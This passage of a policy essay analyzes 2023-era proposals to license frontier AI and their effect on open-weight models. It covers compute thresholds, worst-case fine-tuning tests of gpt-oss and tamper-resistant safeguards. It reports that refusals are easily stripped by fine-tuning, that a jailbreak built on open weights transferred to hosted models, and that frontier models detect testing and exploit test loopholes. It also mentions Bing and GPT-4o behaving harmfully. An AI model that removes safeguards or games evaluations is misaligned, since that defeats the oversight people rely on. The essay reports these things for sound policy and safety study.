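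He was franker about how hard it was to set the threshold. He said GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well and was fairly easy to regulate because only a handful of such models existed. He then imagined an academic building an open-source model that does only four things well and needs fewer chips and less data, but could help somebody create the next pandemic virus, and said that model would need controls too. He called this a "conundrum" because a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies have one, and people who don't need one shouldn't have to apply.

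Smith's example shows a weakness in the framework. The academic's model is not general-purpose, so it would need a license only if the government classed its use as high-risk. By the time anyone knew how people were using it, the weights would already be public.

### Smith on open source

In his written testimony, Smith listed "the impact to open source models" among the consequences that Congress still had to consider, and he wanted to preserve an innovative open-source ecosystem. But he also proposed that developers of highly capable models "would have to use licensed AI cloud infrastructure" to meet the know-your-cloud duty from his May plan. That rule would be very hard to combine with open weights.

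In May, Smith left some room to argue that a licensed model could run outside a licensed data center, but this sentence leaves much less. He may have thought of open-source models as smaller ones that the rule would not affect, but his own example of the academic shows why size is not a reliable way to tell which models it would affect.

At the hearing he offered a partial solution. Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its data centers so that customers could run open-source models there without being able to use them for serious harm. That could work for customers who choose Microsoft's cloud, but the controls wouldn't apply to someone who runs the same model at home, which anyone planning harm would have every reason to do.

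An argument between Hawley and Smith about children gave the clearest example of how hosting a model lets its developer fix problems quickly, although nobody connected it to releasing weights. Hawley brought up a New York Times journalist whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot had urged to leave his wife. Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day. A developer could not have fixed copies on other people's computers that quickly, or perhaps at all. Hawley was unimpressed because the fix came after the failure, and he did not want children to be "guinea pigs" for such lessons. Smith said he was not asking for trust, and that this was why there should be a licensing obligation, but Hawley pointed out that none existed.

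### Dally's USB drive

Dally doubted that the government could control who builds models. He told the subcommittee that the parameters of most models, "even the very large ones", would fit on a large USB drive, and that people could train models in a data center anywhere in the world. He was right about the drive, since the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes when stored at two bytes per weight, a common format.

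Dally concluded that the government could effectively regulate the use and deployment of models but would find it hard to regulate their creation, because developers would go abroad. In his written testimony, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (Dally, 2023), he said that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements", as driving, medicine and banking are. At the hearing he softened this to "could be", when necessary. He thought oversight should depend on the consequences of a mistake, so a model that chooses a medical procedure would need more oversight than one that controls a building's temperature.

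Dally would also have set the threshold for frontier models higher than the senators did. He counted only future models that would "vastly exceed" anything then available. He specifically excluded ChatGPT and Llama, whose abilities and limits he thought developers and millions of users had explored thoroughly. That was too confident, since users had often found new abilities and new ways around safeguards after a release. But he accepted that frontier models might have unexpected capabilities and that developers should not release them until they were safe.

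His argument about portability also has an implication he did not want, which is that the government will struggle to regulate the use of a model that fits on a USB drive, at least by people who are hiding it. Ossoff made this point with the example of a model that helps an unsophisticated person build a weapon of mass destruction, asking how anyone could know that somebody had loaded it onto an offline device.

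None of the witnesses had a good answer. Hartzog said there were limits to what anyone could know, and feared that trying to track everything would require unprecedented surveillance. Smith pointed to banking, where know-your-customer rules had done a lot of good for 30 years without being perfect. Banks can check their customers because the money passes through them, but nothing passes through the developer when someone runs a downloaded model.

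Portability is therefore a better argument for controlling the release of dangerous weights than for regulating use instead of creation. Dally also insisted that no country or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development, and that customers who could not buy Nvidia's chips would buy somebody else's. He had an obvious commercial interest in this view. Blumenthal noted that the Biden administration had already blocked the sale of some advanced chips to China, and Smith thought that "somebody else will" was not a good enough reason to sell to anyone.

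### Hartzog's half measures

By contrast, Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, warned against "AI half-measures", steps that are necessary but not sufficient and that can persuade lawmakers they have done enough. His examples included audits, assessments, certifications, transparency, efforts to reduce bias, and ethical principles. He argued that companies turn such procedures into box-checking that leaves a harmful business model intact.

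Several of these measures were in the framework, but Hartzog did not consider licensing a half measure. He thought it could be "a powerful correction" because companies would have to prove themselves worthy of trust before entering the market. He wanted them to justify their systems "by proving they will not harm us", so that the public would no longer bear the risk.

Whether the framework met that standard would have depended on what a license required. If a company could get one by keeping four programs on file, licensing would be the sort of paperwork he was warning about. Requiring proof of safety would be far more demanding, and hardest for open-weight developers, who would have to answer for whatever strangers might later do to the model.

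Hartzog also thought that some systems should not exist at all, and said that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether one should. The senators would have licensed facial recognition, but he wanted to ban its unconstrained use, along with emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring.

Dally said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", but Hartzog wrote that "the toothpaste is never out of the tube" when lawmakers want to curtail a technology. Dally is right about weights that are already public, because no law can recall them. But a government can still forbid companies to build products on those weights and decide what happens to the next model, which supports Hartzog's view.

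### The bill that did not follow

Blumenthal told the hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. He had given the news site CTInsider the more modest goal of having a "detailed legislative proposal" ready for Congress by then, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

Senator Kennedy, the Republican who had asked Altman for his reforms in May, did not believe it. He said the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked deliberately designed, and he expected baby steps. His own bill with Senator Brian Schatz would only have required telling consumers when a "robot" had produced what they were seeing and who owned it. Hawley himself joined Amy Klobuchar and two other senators that day in introducing a narrower bill against deceptive AI-generated content in elections. The framework listed election interference as a harm, but banning it did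 not require a license.

Blumenthal and Hawley do not appear to have turned the licensing plan into a bill in 2023 or 2024. A September 2024 copy of *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted. In 2025 the two senators introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems for federal testing before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

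## Would a license have required hosted access?

Most of the 2023 proposals would have let developers go on publishing the weights of ordinary models, and most would have made it hard or impossible to publish the weights of the most capable ones. Few of the people behind them said so directly. When critics said that licensing would end open weights, they could have meant any of these claims:

- Publishing the weights would be illegal.
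- Publishing would be legal in principle, but the license would have conditions that only a host can meet.
- Publishing would be legal and a developer could meet the conditions, but the cost of complying or the risk of lawsuits would put it off.

Each is true of some proposals and false of others.

### Bans, host-only conditions and deterrents

Matheny and Bengio came closest to an outright ban. Matheny wanted the government to stop companies from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability, and Bengio wanted only license holders to have access to sufficiently capable models. But neither proposal would have required hosted access, because Matheny objected only to free sharing and Bengio's license holders could have run models on their own computers.

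Smith's plan would have kept models in licensed data centers, restricting weights more tightly than either of the other two proposals, although he never proposed a ban. A developer could still have had another licensed operator host its model.

Under the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, whether a model needed hosted access would depend on its risk assessment. A model with no severe risks could be posted online for anyone to download. One with some severe risks would need safeguards, most of which work only if the model is hosted.

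Blumenthal and Hawley set conditions that an open-weight developer could largely have met, so their framework would have worked mainly as a deterrent. They wanted people to be able to sue AI companies over harm from "their" models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, explain how developers might be liable under existing law. A court could find a developer negligent for failing to take reasonable care, including care to prevent foreseeable crimes. They cite a 1999 federal case that held that gun manufacturers had a duty to reduce the chance of their guns reaching people likely to misuse them.

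New York's highest court rejected that duty in 2001, in the same litigation, which weakens the precedent. A developer that published its weights in 2023 faced legal uncertainty, but no settled rule made it liable for what strangers did with them. The senators' framework could have created such a rule.

The table below compares the conditions in the main proposals. "Yes" means the proposal included or suggested the condition, and a dash means it did not clearly do so. The table leaves out Matheny and Bengio, who would have limited sharing directly.

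| Proposal | Testing before release | Monitoring after release | Know-your-customer checks | Patching | Withdrawal or revocation | Approved data centers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Marcus | Yes | Yes, by an agency | – | – | Yes | – |
| Smith | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| White paper: no severe risk | Yes | Repeat assessments | – | – | – | – |
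| White paper: some severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Hadfield's registry | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Amodei | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Yes | Incident reports | – | – | – | – |
| **Could an open-weight developer comply?** | Yes | Partly | Not with a public download | It can offer a patch but not impose it | Only for copies it controls | No |

Testing is by far the most common condition, and an open-weight developer can meet it. Only Smith's plan and the white paper's stricter level include several conditions that require hosted access.

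Revocation is harder to classify because it is a power of the regulator, not a requirement on the applicant. An agency like the one Altman proposed would probably have wanted much stronger evidence before licensing a release it couldn't undo.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. People download that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

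Know-your-customer checks do not strictly need a host either. Seger and colleagues suggest gated downloads, in which a developer vets each recipient, records who has the weights and, where possible, puts a unique fingerprint in each copy. The recipient can then work with the model privately. Meta had tried something similar with LLaMA, apparently without the fingerprints. A fingerprint might have shown who leaked the weights, but it would not have recovered the copies.

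### Howard's argument that open release would end

On 10 July 2023, four days after the white paper came out, Jeremy Howard published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the fullest argument that such rules would end the open release of capable models. Howard (2023) based the argument on a comparison between foundation models and computers. Both are general-purpose devices, and nobody can make a computer that can be used to write letters but not blackmail threats.

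Howard argued that if the law requires a developer to ensure that its model is safe, the developer can only keep the model to itself and offer the public a narrow service, as OpenAI does with GPT-4. An open-weight developer could train its model in the same way and on the same data as a hosted model that the regulator had approved, but it could not give the same guarantee, because anyone could fine-tune the model for a new purpose. Howard concluded that the white paper's safety guarantees were "incompatible with open source frontier models".

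He worried even more about what would follow. People who have a model's weights can study it, alter it and use it to build better models, while everyone else gets only what the service allows. If AI became extremely powerful, anyone who wanted money or power would try to get full access. Some would spend the roughly $100 million he thought it took to train a model, some would steal the weights, and some would seek jobs at the companies that had them or the agencies that issued licenses. He feared that those who succeeded might become more powerful than any state.

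This argument has some tension in it, since a few companies could hardly keep control of models as easy to steal as Howard thought. But he expected criminals and people with friends inside the companies to get copies too, and his complaint was that the law-abiding public would not.

Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI, much as Montgomery did. People would be liable for harm they did with a model. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks in advance. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers. He thought this would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

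### How far the argument holds

If Howard's claim is about open weights in general, it is wrong, because he held the white paper to a stricter standard than Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. A rule against every possible misuse would rule out open weights, but it would also rule out computers and pens. Anderljung and colleagues were concerned only with severe risks to public safety, and only where a model significantly increased them. A model that could write a blackmail threat but not help start a pandemic could still fall into their lowest risk level, where frontier AI rules would add no restrictions on release. They also suggested exempting every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

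His argument is much more convincing for the most powerful models. He was writing about a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If AI instead stopped improving before it became dangerous, he thought the rules would at worst be unnecessary and allow some regulatory capture, and "we can live with it". The most powerful models would be very unlikely to qualify for the lowest risk level. They would have to stay unreleased or be offered with customer checks and limits on fine-tuning, which are impossible with a public download.

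So Howard was probably right about how the white paper's proposals would affect the models he cared about. But the white paper's case for caution was also strongest for those models. People still disagree about whether giving everyone such a model would help defenders more than attackers. Howard thought it would, because most people are not malicious and because a whole society with full access would find and counter threats better than the staff of a few companies.

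Seger and colleagues doubted that openness helps fix AI models as much as it helps fix ordinary software. When somebody finds a flaw in open-source software, the developers can usually fix it and send out an update, but flaws in AI models take longer to find and are harder to fix. Open models can also expose weaknesses in hosted ones. Researchers used the weights of Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 to develop a way around safeguards that also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. This is a real drawback of openness, but a frontier license would not have prevented it, because both open models were far too small to need one.

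Howard's case against regulating development at all is weaker. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He overlooked that a model can be stolen or used internally before release. He also thought limits on training compute were impossible to enforce, since volunteers around the world could pool their gaming computers to train a model. Some might, but a license could still be worth having if it covered the large companies building the most capable models.

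### Too risky "at least initially"

Seger and colleagues published their report in September 2023. Three of them, Anderljung, Korinek and Schuett, had also worked on the white paper, so their support for the white paper's general approach is not independent. But they examined open release in much more detail. Their first recommendation was to accept that publishing the weights of some very powerful models would be too dangerous, "at least initially". They did not claim that any existing model was too risky or make any prediction about the next generation.

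Seger and colleagues largely agreed with Howard that a model may behave safely while its developer hosts it but not once its weights are public. Howard took this as a reason not to regulate models, whereas Seger and colleagues wanted to give testers fine-tuning access before release so that they could find out what an attacker could turn the model into.

Stability AI released version 1.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with a safety filter that users could easily disable. For later versions, the company removed inappropriate images from the training data instead. A regulator who tested version 1.0 with the filter on would have learned very little about what people could do with it.

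Seger and colleagues preferred to release a model in stages, starting with hosted access, so that the developer could watch how people misused it before deciding whether to publish the weights. They accepted that hosting limits some research. Outsiders can run many safety tests through an API, but studying a model's inner workings requires nearly full access. If academics depend on a company's goodwill for access, the company may also decide what they can study, so the report suggested that an independent body decide who gets access.

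A strict hosting rule would have had a significant drawback for safety research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Under such a rule, those researchers would have had to ask its developer for access.

Seger and colleagues listed licensing as one way to enforce careful release decisions, alongside liability, fines and other penalties. They pointed out that liability is more flexible but comes too late to stop a release, while regulation can apply before anyone publishes the weights. Such a license would require hosted access for a model that posed significant threats, but only until defenses improved or the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks.

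### Which open models would have needed a license

The approximation of training compute introduced earlier, 6 × parameters × training tokens, shows how much depends on where the threshold is. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

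6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 120 times the first figure and 2.6 times the second, so it would have exempted both models.

Blumenthal and Hawley named GPT-4 as an example of a model that needed a license. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Congress had set a compute threshold at that level, Llama 2 would have been well below it. Llama 3.1 405B used almost twice that much compute, so it would probably have needed a license.

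A compute threshold at GPT-4's level would still have missed some better models. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, as the European Commission does, gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The further training that turned this model into R1 added little compute. Yet R1, released in January 2025, was much better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

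| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold of 10^26 | Threshold at GPT-4's compute | Threshold at GPT-4's capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 8.4 × 10^23 | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Exempt | Probably needs a license | Needs a license |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Exempt | Exempt | Needs a license |

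By 2026, a capability threshold at GPT-4's level would have covered every leading open-weight model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP could still miss such models, depending on their design. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would reach the threshold only if it used about 560 billion parameters for each token, 15 times as many as R1 uses. Extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good answers, could raise the total compute.

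By the same arithmetic, training a downloaded model past the threshold is probably a smaller loophole than it first appears. To push Llama 3.1 405B past 10^26 FLOP, someone would have to train it on about 26 trillion more tokens, far more than Meta used to train it. Anyone able to do that would be close to being able to train such a model from scratch.

Alterations that need less compute are a bigger problem. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards adds almost nothing to the compute total, so a regulator could not detect it with a compute threshold. The regulator would have to judge before release what people could do to the model afterward.

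### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to judge this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous risk assessment for an open-weight model should include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it. The white paper had proposed a similar test two years earlier.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a similar model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training. Acting as that attacker, they trained private versions of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests and to do as well as possible at biology and cybersecurity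 tasks.

The refusals were easy to remove. Refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. A regulator should therefore give an open-weight applicant little credit for a model that refuses unsafe requests.

To find out how dangerous the altered models were, Wallace and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It generally did a little better than the best open-weight models of the time.

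In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. None of the models, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the altered models did not reach "High" in either field, and the company published the weights.

Under the white paper's rules, gpt-oss would have had a good case for an open-release license, because OpenAI had tested what an attacker might turn the model into as well as the version it planned to publish. But the lowest risk level required severe harm to be extremely unlikely even after substantial enhancement, and the evidence was not strong enough to show this. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They did not try putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most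 of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon.

A cautious regulator might instead have put gpt-oss at the "notable uncertainty" level, which had a monitoring period of perhaps 12 months. OpenAI could have offered hosted access during that time, but rival open-weight models are improving quickly, and the people who wanted the weights might have had little interest in them a year later.

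The cost of such a test could also deter applicants. OpenAI used its best training methods, data it had built with biosecurity experts and a lot of computing power. A university or small company could not easily do the same, so the government would probably have to run or pay for the test. Otherwise, a rule meant to ensure fair treatment of open weights would mainly help the largest developers.

The finding also applies only to a model from 2025. That July, OpenAI had already begun to treat a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. If open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind, they would have reached similar abilities between January and July 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued, and noted that a series of releases could get there without any one of them being a big step. Once a model has a dangerous ability,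 its developer can pass the test only by showing that attackers could not get past the safeguards.

### Safeguards that survive modification

In July 2023, Amodei challenged advocates of openness to find ways to release models with safeguards that were harder to remove. Researchers have since made progress, mostly by controlling what a model learns in the first place.

Developers usually add safeguards after a model's initial training, by teaching it to refuse certain requests or suppress certain knowledge. Attackers can often undo this with a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. They automatically filtered out biology documents that could help with weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. The strictest filter removed between 8 and 9 percent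 of the documents. Even the more elaborate filter, which used a second program to check flagged documents, took less than 1 percent of the compute needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of safeguards could withstand.

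These results are encouraging, but the models were small. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the 10^26 threshold. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05 percent of the original training data. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget of millions of dollars and could have used many more tokens.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it never learned if someone supplies that information in a prompt or lets the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues found that an additional safeguard helped, but none of the defenses they tested held up when an attacker combined further training with outside information.

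OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the material from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general abilities whose developers had not cut the biology data in the same way. Gpt-oss was about as good at biology as they would have expected without the reduction. Casper and colleagues think the results may depend on how developers filter, but companies often publish too little detail for outsiders to compare methods.

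Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well against simpler tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering can prevent hacking, because defending a computer system requires much of the same knowledge as attacking one.

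A licensing agency would also need a standard way to measure how well a safeguard resists tampering, and researchers have only begun to develop one. Before *TamperBench* (2026), they mostly chose their own attacks and measures of success, so an official could not have fairly compared two applicants' claims that their safeguards were durable. *TamperBench* compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of attack.

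Even with good measurements, the agency could not require a safeguard that nobody can remove. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. A license could require that restoring a dangerous ability cost an attacker about as much as building a comparable model. None of the 2023 proposals included such a test. An open-weight developer might eventually pass it for biological weapons by leaving the relevant science out of the training data. Passing it for hacking would be much harder, because a model that knew too little to attack a network might also be of little use for defending one.

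## Objections to licensing and the replies

Better ways to measure tamper-resistant safeguards would help a regulator treat open-weight developers fairly, but would not satisfy everyone who opposed licensing. Some critics thought licensing would protect the largest companies, or that no government could run it. Others saw too little evidence that open weights were dangerous, or thought that requiring a license to publish them might violate the US First Amendment's protection of free speech.

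### A license for incumbents

Alex Ratner, chief executive of the AI company Snorkel AI, objected to licensing the day after Altman's testimony in May 2023. He agreed that the risks of AI were serious. But according to BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023), he called the argument for licensing "self-serving" and said licensing would give a few large companies "state-regulated monopolies on AI models".

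In June 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that letting only a few companies build the best models could make AI more dangerous. Thousands of applications would then depend on the same models, they wrote in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. An attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every application that used it. If many employers screened job applicants with the same model, they might all reject the same person. The licensed companies would also gain influence over policy, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand AI.

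More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in October 2023. It warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition, though it did not mention licensing. Some signatories had a commercial interest, including Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, but the security expert Bruce Schneier and the journalist Maria Ressa signed too. Tim O'Reilly also signed, three months after helping to propose a national registry of large models, so he presumably thought registration and openness were compatible.

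Some evidence from other industries suggests that licensing can keep competitors out. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article written mostly by Stanford researchers, cites an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $1.1 billion. The evidence on occupational licensing is more mixed. A 2015 White House report found that it reduces employment in the licensed occupations, but studies of previously unregulated health care jobs found that licensing improved the quality of care.

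The usual reply is that a high threshold would spare small developers. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed plan for a federal approval scheme, calls the burden on small firms a "shallow" challenge. Training a frontier model already cost more than $100 million, so few small firms could build one. The government could subsidize those that did, perhaps with applicant fees, which already fund part of the FDA's work. Salvador also notes that most tests of an AI model take far less time than a clinical trial, so the drug industry's costs are probably a poor guide to what AI approval would cost. But he accepts that approval agencies tend to favor large, established producers.

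Another approach would be to license only already dominant companies. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in July 2023 that would have required the largest technology platforms, including those offering generative AI, to get a license to operate. This would protect new competitors but do less for safety. As Guha and colleagues note, OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

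The reply about thresholds and subsidies is fairly convincing for small companies that build ordinary models, but much less so for competitors that release frontier models openly. A subsidy can pay for tests, but it can't give a developer control over copies others have downloaded. The competitor most affected might be a large company such as Meta, which gives away models that compete with products its rivals sell.

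Open weights don't solve market concentration either. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that open models increase competition among companies that build on them, but will probably do little about the concentrated markets for chips and computing. Even so, the licensing proposals would have removed one of the few checks on the leading AI companies. Whether that was worth it depends on how dangerous the models were and whether the license would have worked.

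### Tests, staff and falling costs

Guha and colleagues argue that it is much harder to set a standard for a foundation model than for a car. A regulator can test a car by crashing it in ways that resemble real accidents, but a model's developer doesn't know all the ways people will use it. Developers also update their models often, so the regulator would have to decide which updates require a new license. It could not ignore them all, because an update can make a model worse, as happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users.

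The FDA has some experience with this problem. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and had begun to explore plans that would let the original approval cover certain future updates. But those devices have a specific medical purpose, which makes them easier to test than a model that people use for almost anything.

Carpenter and Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval regulation would fit frontier AI poorly if a government applied it too simply. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, had written a history of the FDA's power over drugs. The difficulties the paper lists include defining the product and dealing with harms whose probability nobody can estimate.

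Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about enforcement. A malicious developer can ignore the law, so the government would have to watch data centers for large training runs. As training got cheaper, it would have to watch more data centers. They thought licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

One of their examples was Falcon, an open-weight model that its developers trained on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the cloud prices they cite, that would cost from about $800,000, at $1.44 an hour, to almost $2.3 million. Falcon shows how cheaply someone could build a good model in 2023, but it would not have needed a license under the threshold of 10^26 operations. Even at maximum speed throughout, its chips would have performed only about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of that.

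The trend is a bigger problem than the example. Salvador cites research that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, while the amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about four each year. Starting from the $150 million he gives for a model at the threshold in 2024:

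cost after *t* years ≈ $150 million ÷ 4^*t*

After four years, the cost would be about $600,000. Salvador cites a similar forecast of $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

The cost of performing 10^26 operations would fall much more slowly, because better algorithms don't make each operation cheaper. It would still be almost $40 million after four years. A fixed compute threshold would therefore keep exempting most small developers, which is the best reply to the objection about competition, but it would miss a growing number of capable models. A capability threshold would cover those models, but it would strengthen the objection by requiring many more small developers to get licenses.

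Salvador acknowledges the problem and calls it a "deep" challenge. He suggests letting the agency change the threshold and apply lighter rules to less risky models. His main argument is that approval can work while only a few companies can afford to build frontier models. He based his scheme largely on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. It has these steps:

1. Before training a model above the compute threshold, a company describes its plans, predicts how the model's capabilities will develop, and shows that its security is adequate. The agency then authorizes the training.
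2. While the company trains the model, the agency monitors the run. Together they draw up a list of safety requirements and plan experiments to check each one.
3. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the agency verifies the results.
4. If the model passes, the agency specifies how the company may deploy it and what safety measures must continue afterward.

Salvador's proposal is much more specific than anything Altman or the senators proposed, and it combines a development license with a deployment license. It would probably make releasing open weights difficult. Salvador thinks the largest risk is that a foreign state or another well-resourced group gets full access to a highly capable model, and publishing the weights would give it that access.

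Staffing would also be difficult. A survey Salvador cites found that only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates worked in government. The FAA's certification service, by comparison, employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other experts. He thinks an AI agency could manage with fewer because it would have few applications at a time and companies would do much of the testing. That is plausible, but relying on companies' testing would leave the agency dependent on the companies it was supposed to check.

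A licensing agency would also need reliable tests, which Salvador said researchers should improve urgently. The US and British governments had already set up AI safety institutes to work on them. Some tests improved, including OpenAI's attempt to find out what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that testing before release has become harder in other ways, because frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This is a serious problem for a scheme modeled on aviation, because an aircraft's performance doesn't depend on whether it is being inspected.

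An American license also could not have stopped DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from publishing R1's weights, and the US government would have struggled to stop Americans from downloading them. Guha and colleagues compare the problem to export controls, which came to focus on hardware because governments found software hard to track.

The objections that a license would be unenforceable and that it would reduce competition could both be right if large American companies obeyed the law while foreign developers ignored it. Americans would then have fewer domestic open-weight models to choose from, and anyone planning harm could use a foreign one. If the best open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, as Casper and colleagues report, the license might delay the spread of a dangerous capability by about that long. That delay could still be useful if governments used it to prepare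 defenses. Licensing would be much more effective if other countries with leading AI companies adopted it too.

Some critics preferred measures that would require less of the government. The Stanford HAI policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI regulator might duplicate the work of existing agencies. It favored incident reporting and independent audits under government oversight, which would help officials learn about the risks without a drastic increase in staff. These measures would leave developers free to publish weights.

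### How much danger open weights add

In a 2023 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and explained how someone might make them. The researchers who reported the exercise concluded that language models would make such pathogens widely accessible once scientists had identified them. But Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, so the exercise did not show that chatbots made an attack any easier.

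Kapoor and colleagues set out a test for studies of this kind. They were 25 researchers, including Narayanan and one person from Meta, and they wanted to measure marginal risk. They argued that a full analysis should have six parts:

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
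4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with hosted models or older technology.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open weights made the world more dangerous, though their findings could still be correct. They also cited two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet.

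The clearest evidence of harm from open weights was the sexual images of real people made without their consent, which Blumenthal had raised. But many open image generators can run on a phone or laptop, and none of the main compute thresholds proposed for frontier models would have covered them. A frontier license would therefore have been a poor way to address this problem.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for cyberattacks that use AI to search for flaws in software. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find the flaws first. A host also can't easily tell an attacker from a company checking its own software, so hosted access offers less protection here than it might seem to. But Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not drastically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have become much better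 at hacking since early 2024, so the low rating may no longer hold.

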